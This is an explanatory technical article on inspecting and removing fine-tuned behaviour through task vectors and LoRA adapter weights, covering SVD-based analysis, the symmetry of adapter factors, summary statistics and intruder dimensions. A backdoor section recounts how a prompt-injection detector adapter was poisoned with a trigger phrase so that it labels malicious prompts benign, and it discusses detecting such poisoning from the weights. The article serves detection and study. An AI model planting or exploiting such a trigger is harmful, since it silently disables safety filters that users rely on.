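# Inspecting and Removing Fine-Tuned Behaviour through Task Vectors and LoRA Adapters

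## What a fine-tuning delta is, and what inspecting or removing one means

Fine-tuning adapts a neural network to a narrower purpose. A developer takes a base model, usually one that a large laboratory has trained on a vast body of text or images, and continues training it on a much smaller set of examples, such as legal summaries or drawings in one style. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The architecture normally stays the same, so any change in the model's behaviour comes from the difference between the old weights and the new ones.

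That difference is a collection of numbers that a developer can save in a separate file, publish, add to another copy of the base model, or subtract. Someone worried about what fine-tuning did to a model can therefore study the change alone, and someone who wants to remove a behaviour can try subtracting the change. How well either works depends on how far the behaviour is confined to one part of the weights and disappears when that part is removed, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

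### Deltas, task vectors and adapters

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. In a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has four matrices in its attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and two or three more in its MLP part, which processes each position separately. Write W₀ for one of these matrices in the base model and W_ft for the same matrix after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning delta for that matrix is

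ΔW = W_ft − W₀

The same subtraction over every weight in the model gives a vector with one entry per weight, τ = θ_ft − θ₀, where θ₀ is all the base weights and θ_ft is all the fine-tuned ones. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named this a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. One can multiply it by a number λ and add it to the weights θ of any model with the same architecture, which gives θ_new = θ + λτ. Adding it to the base model with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model.

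Researchers who study in-context learning also use "task vector" for a pattern of internal activations that arises while a model processes worked examples in its prompt. Unlike τ, that vector exists only during a run and changes no weights.

A LoRA adapter is a much smaller way to store a delta. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. The trainer freezes W₀ and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product stands in for the change:

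ΔW = (α/r)·BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r caps how many independent directions the adapter can use in that matrix, and the constant α sets the adapter's overall strength. For an input x, the adapted layer outputs W₀x + (α/r)·BAx, computing the base and adapter terms separately before adding them. At the start of training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so ΔW is zero and the adapted model is identical to the base.

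A rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) numbers, compared with d·k in the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, while the full matrix has about 16.8 million, or 128 times as many.

A user who downloads a LoRA adapter gets these thin matrices and a small configuration file. The adapter computes nothing useful without its base model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, one field in the file names that model, and the software loads it first and then adds the adapter.

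In some adapter formats, the delta is not simply the product BA. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong et al., 2024) describes several, including DoRA, which splits each weight matrix into a direction and a set of magnitudes, applies BA to the direction only, and then rescales. Subtracting BA from a DoRA model's final weights would therefore not recover the base weights. The definition ΔW = W_ft − W₀ still holds, but computing the delta requires both full matrices.

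### Splitting a delta into directions

Much of the work on reading deltas relies on singular value decomposition, or SVD. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v and an output direction u, called singular vectors, and a strength σ, called a singular value. The piece multiplies the input's component along v by σ and adds that amount of u to the layer's output. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. By convention, the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

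If a rank-2 adapter changes a matrix through two pieces with strengths 10 and 1, the squared strengths are 100 and 1. The first piece therefore makes up about 99% of the squared size of the change, and someone inspecting what the adapter does to that matrix would start with that piece. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such pieces per matrix, while full fine-tuning of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can produce 4,096.

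The decomposition also avoids an ambiguity in the adapter file, where many different pairs of B and A multiply to the same ΔW. The LoRA variant AdaLoRA trains the update in roughly this form from the start. According to Sun and colleagues, it learns the two sets of singular vectors and the singular values as separate matrices, and uses the singular values to set how much rank each part of the model gets.

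### From cheap training to objects of study

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft developed LoRA to avoid storing a full copy of GPT-3 for every customer task, not to inspect models. Each copy took 350GB. With rank 4 and adapters on only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, the file for each task shrank to 35MB. A hundred adapted models then took about 354GB in total, instead of 35TB for full copies.

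Hu and colleagues justified LoRA by hypothesising that the weight change a task needs has a low "intrinsic rank". They drew on earlier research, which had found that fine-tuning still works when the weights can move only within a small random subspace. For GPT-3, they report that a rank of one or two can be enough in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. This helps inspection somewhat because there is less to look at, but the hypothesis concerns only how many directions a change needs. Any one of those directions may not correspond to something a person would recognise as a behaviour.

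Task arithmetic came a year later and had a different aim, to edit models after training. Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors to combine skills, subtracted them to weaken skills, and used them to form analogies. A single model with two image-classification vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialised models. In one experiment, they found 427 compatible checkpoints on Hugging Face that other people had fine-tuned, and tried adding each one's task vector to their own models.

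Deltas can also serve as training data, with each adapter as one data point. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters, some benign and some with a planted fault, and trained a classifier to predict which kind an adapter is from its weights. The classifier needs no prompts and never runs the language model.

### Merging, detaching and subtracting

A user can keep an adapter separate while the model runs, or merge it by computing W₀ + (α/r)·BA once and storing the result. Hu and colleagues valued merging for its speed. Earlier adapter designs inserted extra layers, which slowed GPT-2 medium by 21% to 30% when it processed one short input at a time. A merged LoRA model runs exactly as fast as the original. It no longer contains a separate adapter, though anyone who still has B and A can subtract their scaled product to recover W₀.

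Detaching means unloading an adapter that has not been merged into the base model. Hugging Face's standard library supports this by letting users load, switch and delete adapters on one base model. Detaching leaves the base model, with whatever documentation and test results it already had.

Negation, the subtraction that Ilharco and colleagues proposed, goes further than detaching. On a line through weight space with the base model at 0 and the fine-tuned model at 1, detaching moves from 1 back to 0. Negation produces θ₀ − λτ, which lies at −λ, on the far side of the base, at a point no training run visited. The idea is that if moving in one direction strengthens a behaviour, moving in the opposite direction should weaken it, even below the base model's level. Because this might also damage the rest of the model, the effects have to be measured. Ilharco and colleagues therefore chose λ on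 held-out data and tested every edited model on control tasks, which covered abilities the edit was supposed to leave alone.

"Removing" a fine-tuned behaviour can refer to two operations that produce different models. Restoring the base model undoes the fine-tuning, while negation is used to reduce a behaviour the base model already had.

### Backdoors, and the scale of sharing

People who download adapters worry most about backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Sun and colleagues write it as a two-branch function that gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and the model's normal output otherwise. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output.

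*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a few poisoned training examples can plant a backdoor in an adapter. The adapter was meant to help a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, flag prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack an AI system's instructions. Lelle took 25 malicious prompts from a training set of 546 examples, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each, labelled them benign, and added these copies to the set. In the first test run, the resulting adapter labelled every malicious prompt that began with the phrase as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without the poisoned examples, so a buyer who tested only the advertised task would not have noticed the backdoor.

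The number of adapters in circulation is uncertain. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, call Hugging Face's hub the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. In its spring report of March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models on the hub, including over 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, but did not count adapters separately. Sun and colleagues cite just over 10,000 adapters for January 2024. Lelle's May 2026 estimate of "hundreds of thousands" is plausible given the hub's growth, but Lelle gives no count to support it.

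The evidence on adapters' share of models is better. Hugging Face's post *Beyond LoRA* (June 2026) sampled 20,834 model cards (the description pages for models) that mention exactly one parameter-efficient fine-tuning technique, and 98.4% of them named LoRA. On a separate site for image models, 7,111 of 10,000 sampled checkpoints were LoRAs. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) finds that adapter use has grown, from about half of the models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, to an overwhelming majority of those derived from newer models such as Flux and Llama 3.

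Someone who downloads a model often has little besides the weights to judge it by. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on the Hugging Face hub and found that model cards further down the lineage are shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. According to Hugging Face, about half of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads, so there is often little chance that an earlier user has already caught a problem.

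### Three claims that can come apart

Inspecting or removing a fine-tuned behaviour through its delta relies on one or more of three claims: that people can learn something true about the behaviour from the delta's numbers without running the model, that the delta causes the behaviour, and that removing the delta removes the behaviour. These claims are distinct, but they sound like stages of a single claim, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

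Lelle's adapters show that a backdoor can be hard to detect in the weights and still be active and removable. On the 1.5B model, a single statistic computed from the weights separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one) of 1.000. On the 7B model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The backdoor was no weaker on the 7B model, and it took hold with fewer poisoned examples. Detaching a 7B adapter still removes everything the poisoned examples put into the weights, even though the statistic no longer detects it reliably.

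Inspecting an adapter's weights can also reveal a real trace of poisoning but mislead about which component matters most to the backdoor. In the 1.5B adapters, the poisoning left its largest mark on one MLP matrix, gate_proj. Lelle then tested which components the backdoor depended on using activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. Patching gate_proj cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 10%, while patching another matrix, down_proj, cut it to 3%. The gap is modest and gate_proj clearly matters, but ranking the matrices by their visible marks would have placed it above down_proj, even though patching down_proj had the larger effect.

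Removing a fine-tuning delta can fail to eliminate a behaviour even when the delta clearly made it more common. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Removing the delta only returns that share to 4.8%, because the base model already produced some toxic text. Negating the delta lowered it further, to 0.8%.

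## Putting an adapter's weights into a comparable form

Two adapters can change a model in exactly the same way even if their files contain completely different numbers. Two files with identical matrices can also change the same model by different amounts, because a setting stored elsewhere scales them. Anyone who wants to compare adapters, or train a classifier on them, first has to work out the weight change ΔW that each file represents and then describe it in a standard way.

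### What to collect

PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and related methods, saves an adapter as a weights file, a configuration file and a model card. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists what goes into them. To reconstruct the change to every matrix, an inspector needs:

- Both factors, A and B, for every adapted matrix, and the name of the matrix they belong to. Names differ between tools. The company Thinking Machines, for example, supplies a function that renames the weights from its Tinker training service to match the base model's names.
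- The rank and α, with any exceptions for individual layers. The shape of A gives the rank, but nothing in the factors gives α.
- The scaling rule. A variant called rsLoRA multiplies BA by α/√r instead of the usual α/r.
- The exact version of the base model. The configuration file has a field for this, but it can be empty, as it is in Hugging Face's own example.
- Everything else that training changed. Trainers can also train bias terms, save full copies of chosen layers, or train the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of a few selected tokens. DoRA adapters also store their magnitudes. BA contains none of these.

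The configuration file may not record all of this. PEFT can load an adapter whose file lists only the adapter type and the adapted modules, and fills in the rest with defaults. Hugging Face advises people who convert adapters from other formats to leave out settings they don't understand, and gives the rsLoRA flag as an example. Leaving out a setting is harmless if it affects only the start of training, but the rsLoRA flag changes the adapter's strength every time the model runs. At rank 64, the rsLoRA scale α/√r is eight times the standard scale α/r.

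Other settings determine where ΔW applies. According to Hugging Face's LoRA documentation, GPT-2 stores its matrices transposed, which swaps the input and output directions. Many language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, and an adapter may change one or both uses. An "activated" LoRA applies its ΔW only from a chosen token sequence onwards.

A few methods alter the base weights before training begins, so the fine-tuning delta differs from BA. PiSSA moves the strongest singular directions of W₀ out of the frozen matrix and into the adapter. If the adapter starts as B₀A₀, with the scale already included, the finished matrix is W₀ − B₀A₀ + BA, and the delta is BA − B₀A₀. Before training, the delta is zero even though BA is already large. Someone who decomposed BA would mostly see the base model's strongest directions and might mistake them for something the adapter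 had learned.

*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024), which trains classifiers on adapter weights, says that PiSSA adapters can go through the same process as ordinary ones. This is true of the symmetry described below, but the process doesn't remove the B₀A₀ offset. PEFT can convert a PiSSA adapter to an ordinary one when saving it. *ENH* (BenjaminBossan, 2024), a change to the library's code, notes that the conversion changes the shapes of the factors, so the saved rank and α have to change too.

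### Recovering a delta from merged weights

When only a merged model is available, an inspector with the right base model can load both in 32-bit precision, match their matrices by name, and subtract the base weights to get ΔW = W_merged − W₀. This works even after PEFT's merge-and-unload function has run. Hugging Face's warning that users can't unmerge a model after that refers to unmerging with the library, which no longer has the adapter.

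An SVD of the result helps show what kind of training produced it. A merged rank-16 adapter should leave up to 16 singular values that are clearly larger than the rest, which are rounding noise. Keeping only the components with those larger values gives a low-rank delta again. If there is no such gap, the developer may have used full fine-tuning, or the inspector may have subtracted the wrong base model.

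Rounding can permanently erase part of the change. Many language models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00024 apart. If an adapter adds 0.0001 to such a weight and the developer saves the merged model in bfloat16, the weight rounds back to its old value, and subtracting the base weight gives zero. The merged model has also lost that part of the adapter, so the recovered delta accurately describes the merged model but not the original adapter.

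If a developer merged two adapters into a model, subtracting the base weights recovers only the adapters' sum. The sum of two rank-8 adapters can have rank 16, and it then splits into two rank-8 pieces in infinitely many ways. The weights alone don't show which split was the original.

### Why raw factors mislead

For any invertible r × r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix G rescales or mixes its columns, and multiplying A by G⁻¹ cancels the change, so the product BA stays the same. These matrices form the general linear group, GL(r), so researchers call the freedom to choose G the GL(r) symmetry of an adapter.

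At rank one, G is a nonzero number. If B = (2, 0)ᵀ, A = (0, 3) and α/r = 1, the product BA is a 2 × 2 matrix with 6 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. With G = 10, the factors become (20, 0)ᵀ and (0, 0.3), but the product is the same.

A simple way to compare two files is to flatten each into a list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the lists here, (2, 0, 0, 3) and (20, 0, 0, 0.3), it is 40.9 / (3.61 × 20.00), or about 0.57. Setting G = −1 flips the sign of both factors, so the first list becomes (−2, 0, 0, −3). Its cosine similarity with the original is −1, although the update is identical. Reversing an adapter therefore means flipping the sign of only one factor.

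Real adapters have this problem because each training run normally starts from a different random A. When Putterman and colleagues trained a plain neural network on raw factors to predict how well image adapters followed their prompts, it did no better than guessing. Methods such as LoRA-FA, which freezes A and trains only B, are an exception. The B matrices of adapters that share the same frozen A are directly comparable if the rows of A are linearly independent.

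### The QR–SVD form

The SVD of ΔW doesn't depend on which B and A produced it, so it can serve as a canonical form. The obvious way to compute it is to multiply out BA, which produces a very large matrix. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get the same result from the thin factors:

1. Multiply B by α/r, so that the scale is part of the factors. (Han and colleagues write ΔW simply as BA, which leaves this step to the user.)
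2. Split B into Q_B R_B. The columns of Q_B are perpendicular and have length one, and R_B is a small r × r matrix. This is a QR decomposition.
3. Split Aᵀ into Q_A R_A in the same way.
4. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, so that ΔW = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ.
5. Take the SVD of M, which gives M = ÛΣV̂ᵀ.
6. Compute U = Q_B Û and V = Q_A V̂. Then ΔW = UΣVᵀ, which is its SVD.

The method works because multiplying by Q_B or Q_A preserves lengths and angles, so M and ΔW have the same nonzero singular values. In the rank-one example, the first pair gives M = 2 × 3 = 6 and the second gives M = 20 × 0.3 = 6. Both pairs have strength 6, output direction (1, 0) and input direction (0, 1).

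This method takes O((d_out + d_in)r² + r³) operations, where d_out and d_in are the numbers of rows and columns in ΔW. Han and colleagues give O(d_out·d_in·r) for direct SVD. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is about 2.1 million operations for this method and 268 million for direct SVD, ignoring constant factors. In their timing test, this method took a median of 0.78 milliseconds and direct SVD took 73, and the results differed only by rounding error.

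The signs of u and v are still ambiguous, because flipping both leaves uvᵀ unchanged. For the example above, the procedure might return (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A fixed rule solves this, such as making the entry with the largest absolute value in each u positive and flipping v to match.

Ties are harder to handle, because when two singular values are equal, any rotation of their two output directions, with the same rotation of the input directions, gives an equally valid SVD. Exact ties are unlikely in trained adapters, but near-ties cause similar trouble because a little noise can swap the order of the two pieces or rotate them a long way. In both cases it is safer to compare the plane the directions span than each direction separately. Directions with a singular value of zero are arbitrary and should be dropped.

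Han and colleagues tested whether the QR–SVD step helps in practice by applying random G matrices to their adapters. Their classifier's predictions stayed nearly constant with the step, however strong the distortion, but became much less consistent without it.

### Building the symmetry into the classifier

Putterman and colleagues leave the factors as they are and design a classifier, GLNet, that gives the same output for every equivalent pair. Its first layer multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψᵀ, which shrinks each factor's long side to about 32. It then multiplies the two results. Replacing B and A with BG and G⁻¹A makes the product ΦBGG⁻¹AΨᵀ, and G cancels. GLNet therefore works from ΦΔWΨᵀ, a learned compression of the update.

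The table compares this with other ways of preparing an adapter for a classifier. Han and colleagues report how much computation QR–SVD takes, and Putterman and colleagues report it for the other methods.

| Input to the classifier | Same result for equivalent factors? | Keeps the whole update? | Preparation cost per matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | No | Yes | (d_out + d_in)r |
| Factors rotated to match a template | Only if G is a rotation or reflection | Yes | (d_out + d_in)r² |
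| Singular values alone | Yes | No | (d_out + d_in)r² |
| Full ΔW | Yes | Yes | d_out·d_in·r |
| QR–SVD pieces | Yes, apart from ties and with a sign rule | Yes | (d_out + d_in)r² + r³ |
| Raw factors, read by GLNet | Yes | Yes | (d_out + d_in)r |

Singular values have no sign ambiguity, but they discard the directions. For example, negating B alone reverses what the adapter does but leaves every singular value unchanged.

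For most inspection work, the QR–SVD form is the better default because a person can read its pieces and any standard classifier can use them. GLNet avoids the problems with signs and ties, but its classifier can only use layers that respect the symmetry. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026), which studies classifiers that take whole networks as input, finds strict symmetry too rigid and proposes a looser version. QR–SVD and GLNet both beat raw factors in most of Han and colleagues' tests, so handling the symmetry matters more than the choice between the two methods.

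### Different ranks, scales and modules

Two adapters for the same base model don't need the same rank to be compared. With the scale already in B, the inner product of two updates is

⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the sizes of the two updates gives their cosine similarity. This never requires the full matrices, and signs and ties don't affect it. All three versions of the rank-one example have a similarity of 1 with one another.

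For a classifier that takes a fixed number of pieces, a lower-rank adapter can be padded with zeros without losing information, but truncating a higher-rank adapter loses some. Putterman and colleagues trained classifiers on rank-4 adapters and tested them on ranks 1 to 32. GLNet and a classifier on the full ΔW mostly still worked, except at rank 1, but a classifier using padded or truncated singular values did not.

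Dividing each update by its total size removes differences in strength, so an inspector can compare the kind of change each adapter makes. This helps when the adapters come from training runs of different lengths. But strength can also be evidence, so the inspector should record it first.

When two adapters cover different modules, the missing deltas are zero, and adding the inner products over all matrices gives a similarity for the whole adapter. This similarity is exactly zero for an adapter on the attention matrices and another on the MLP matrices, even if both produce the same behaviour. It therefore helps to also report the similarity over the shared matrices alone, and how much of each adapter's squared size those matrices contain.

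### What doesn't carry over between base models

The directions in ΔW only have meaning relative to a base model. If two models have different widths, their directions have different numbers of coordinates, so cosine similarity is undefined. If the widths match but the models were trained separately, cosine similarity can be computed but means little, because the 17th coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the 17th in the other. Closely related models can be an exception. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it worked almost as well on adapters for version 1.5.

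Singular values and statistics based on them can be computed for any model, but their typical values differ between models. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised 2,104 adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with five such statistics. After standardisation, the average cosine similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same model family and −0.154 between adapters for different families, so they fit a separate detector for each family. A more flexible classifier may not help either, because one major group of symmetry-respecting designs accepts only networks of a fixed size (*Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, 2026).

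### Common errors

Subtracting the wrong base version adds the difference between the two versions to the delta. If a developer fine-tuned a chat model and the inspector subtracts the original pretrained model, the delta includes all of the weight changes from chat training. The best check is to subtract the matrices that the adapter supposedly did not change, which should give exactly zero. If it doesn't, either the base is wrong or the developer changed more than they documented. With an unmerged adapter, the wrong base leaves BA unchanged but invalidates any comparison with W₀ and any test of the model's behaviour.

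The factor α/r is easy to leave out because many papers write ΔW as BA. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues omit it from their printed formula. Of their five statistics, only the largest singular value and the total size depend on it. The omission does no harm when every adapter has the same α and rank. But two rank-16 adapters with identical A and B matrices and α values of 16 and 64 would look the same, although one changes the weights four times as much.

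Developers sometimes train an adapter on a quantised base Q(W₀), whose weights they have compressed to a few bits each to save memory. The delta is then BA relative to Q(W₀), or BA + Q(W₀) − W₀ relative to the published full-precision weights W₀. The second version includes the compression error, so BA is normally the better record of what training added. However, LoftQ starts the adapter at values that offset the compression error, so some of BA may correct that error.

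Compressing a model after merging makes the adapter's weights harder to recover. A 4-bit format, for example, gives each weight only 16 possible levels within its block, so the rounding error can be larger than the adapter's entire change to that weight.

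## Reading the singular values and directions of a delta

An inspector can learn some facts about an adapter without training a classifier by computing the singular value decomposition of the correctly scaled ΔW. The singular values show how large the update is and whether a few directions dominate it. The directions show which inputs the update responds to and what it adds to the layer's output. Treating the largest components as the most important behaviours is right for some kinds of training but badly wrong for others.

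### Five summary statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues summarise each matrix's update with five numbers:

- The top singular value, σ₁, is the largest factor by which the update can multiply the length of an input.
- The Frobenius norm is the total size of the update. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.
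- The share of the top singular value is σ₁ divided by the sum of all the singular values.
- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the pieces divide the update. If pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 for a single piece and ln r for r equal pieces.
- Kurtosis measures whether a few entries of ΔW are far larger than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the entries' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and some software subtracts the 3.

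The first four depend only on the singular values. Here they are for two rank-3 updates whose singular values both add up to 10:

| Statistic | (8, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | 8 | 4 |
| Frobenius norm | √66 ≈ 8.12 | √34 ≈ 5.83 |
| Share of the top value | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.64 | 1.09 |

The first update's entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64. The second update's entropy is close to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum for three pieces. Some papers compute the share from squared singular values instead, which gives 97% for the first update and 47% for the second, so it's worth checking which version a paper uses.

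Computing kurtosis requires the whole matrix, not just its singular values. For example, a 4 × 4 update with a single entry of 4 and zeros elsewhere has exactly one nonzero singular value, 4, and so does a 4 × 4 update with two rows of 1s and two rows of −1s. The first four statistics are therefore the same for both, but the kurtosis is about 14 for the first and 1 for the second.

### What else moves the numbers

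A large update may only reflect the training settings. α scales both σ₁ and the norm, and a higher learning rate or more training steps usually make the update larger too. The norm also tends to be larger for matrices with more entries, so Lelle divides it by √(d_in·d_out) to get the typical size of one entry.

The entropy of the singular values is at most ln r for an adapter of rank r, or about 2.08 at rank 8 and 4.16 at rank 64. Dividing by ln r puts every adapter on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score still depends on the adapter's rank. An update with eight equal nonzero singular values scores 1 in a rank-8 adapter but 0.5 in a rank-64 adapter, where the other 56 singular values are zero.

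For these reasons, the numbers mean little without a reference set of adapters for the same base model, ideally trained with similar settings. Even with one, size alone may be a poor guide to what an adapter has learned. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested each statistic separately as a sign of poisoning, σ₁ and the norm had average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 for the share, entropy and kurtosis. The best statistic differed between models, and a high value could suggest a poisoned adapter in one model and a clean one in another.

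A delta's size can still carry information about its training when everything else is held constant. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) examined 210 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, each trained on one to six images with otherwise identical settings. Adapters trained on fewer images had larger norms and singular values, which Salama and colleagues attribute to faster overfitting on smaller datasets.

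They then built a simple predictor of dataset size. It matches each layer of a new adapter to the reference adapter with the most similar singular values, and each match counts as a vote for that adapter's dataset size. With 90 reference adapters, it chose correctly among six sizes 69.3% of the time, on subjects the reference adapters had not covered. Using only the norms gave 65.3%, so most of the signal was in the magnitude of the update. The gap between the two is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The full set of singular values helped more when the sizes ranged from 1 to 1,000 images, with 91.9% accuracy against 86.5%, but that test had only five, widely spaced sizes to choose from.

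The method is sensitive to how the adapter was trained. In the version with 1 to 50 images, adding horizontally flipped copies of the training images cut accuracy from 86.1% to 59.7%. Someone with an adapter of unknown origin can't tell from a large norm whether the trainer used few images, a high learning rate or a large α.

### Intruder dimensions

The statistics so far describe ΔW in isolation. Comparing the fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW with W₀ reveals something else, namely whether fine-tuning has given the matrix a strong direction that the base model didn't have. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call such a direction an intruder dimension. They count them as follows:

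1. Compute the SVD of W₀ and of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
3. Compute each one's cosine similarity with every output direction of W₀.
4. If the highest similarity is below a threshold ε, count the direction as an intruder.

Because the signs of singular vectors are arbitrary, the comparison should use absolute values, as *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) does.

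An intruder can be nearly perpendicular to each of W₀'s directions even though those directions span the whole space. For example, a direction that mixes 4,096 perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in LoRA models and almost none in fully fine-tuned ones. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on maths had none. High-rank adapters had few intruders when the scaling factor α was set to twice the rank, but adapters of every rank had them when α was fixed at 8. The number of intruders grew with the size of the training dataset before levelling off, whereas the norms that Salama and colleagues measured shrank as datasets grew. The two studies used different models and training, but together they show that more data doesn't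 necessarily change every statistic in the same direction.

Intruders matter because they are linked to forgetting, in which a fine-tuned model gets worse at things the base model could do. In RoBERTa, a small language model, the number of intruders across learning rates and training stages had a rank correlation of 0.971 with the loss on pretraining text. In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model.

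To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest one in each matrix. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by 33.3%. Shrinking base directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, which is good evidence that the intruders themselves cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues also suggest choosing the adapter with fewer intruders when two do equally well on their task.

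However, the number of intruders alone can be misleading. *VeFA* (2025) reports that in some layers with a moderate number of intruders, those directions held a large part of the update, and that the reverse also occurred.

### Predicting when intruders appear

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for how strong an adapter must be before it creates an intruder in a given matrix:

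s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here γ is the adapter's scale, normally α/r, so the denominator is the top singular value of ΔW. The numerator θ̄ is a critical strength that depends only on the base matrix. Multiplying the adapter by the ratio, s*, would bring it to the threshold. If θ̄ is 6 and the top singular value of ΔW is 4, s* is 1.5, and the adapter as published should create no intruder. Doubling α would raise the top singular value to 8 and lower s* to 0.75, so the adapter would be past the threshold.

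As an adapter's strength increases from zero, its leading component at first only tilts and stretches the base matrix's existing directions a little. The threshold is the point where this component becomes strong enough to stand out from the base spectrum, and the combined matrix gains a new singular vector that points largely along the adapter's own direction.

How strong is strong enough depends on how crowded the top of the base spectrum is. For a square matrix whose p singular values are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, Xie and Alanwar compute

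φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z / (z² − μᵢ²), and θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀)

where z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value μ₁. (Matrices that aren't square need a correction.) A base singular value close to z₀ makes its term in the sum large, so a base matrix with many values near the top has a large φ and a low threshold. The formula assumes that the adapter's leading directions are in no special position relative to the base directions, which means they overlap about equally with all of them. Under that assumption, an exact equation for the new singular value simplifies to a condition with a solution above μ₁ only when the update's strength exceeds θ̄.

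The value of z₀ is a choice. It can't be μ₁, because φ would be infinite there. Moving z₀ within the range that Xie and Alanwar allow changes θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in a typical layer of the main language models they tested. They fixed their choice in code before running the study but didn't record it in a public registry.

They trained 18 adapters on seven base models and ran 9,840 layer scans, increasing the adapter's strength in steps until an intruder appeared. The formula predicted this strength to within a factor of two on 82% of layers, but assigning every layer of an adapter the median threshold from its own scans would score 83%. A harder test is to tell which layers contain intruders at the published strength, since a constant threshold can do no better than chance. On this test, the formula had a mean AUC of 0.89 over the 14 adapters that had layers with and without intruders.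 It worked about as well on six adapters that other people had trained.

A simpler rule, which replaces θ̄ with μ₁, was within a factor of two on only 71% of layers but ranked the layers slightly better (rank correlation 0.72 against 0.66). A variant of the formula that ignores isolated large values in the base spectrum raised the correlation to 0.90. Real intruders appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, so an adapter just below the predicted threshold is likely to have crossed the actual one.

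The same training recipe affected base models very differently. At rank 256, 91% of the layers in Mistral-7B had intruders, while none in OLMo-2 did. Halving the learning rate reduced the Mistral figure to 27% without hurting accuracy on maths problems. An adapter's intruders therefore reflect its base model and training settings as much as what it learned.

The formula also explains the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned two models on the same data and found that each matrix's update was spread over roughly 350 to 390 directions, as estimated by the participation ratio (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, which equals k for k equal pieces. The largest piece had less than 1% of the critical strength. A rank-r LoRA adapter has to fit a comparable change into at most r directions, so its leading piece is much stronger.

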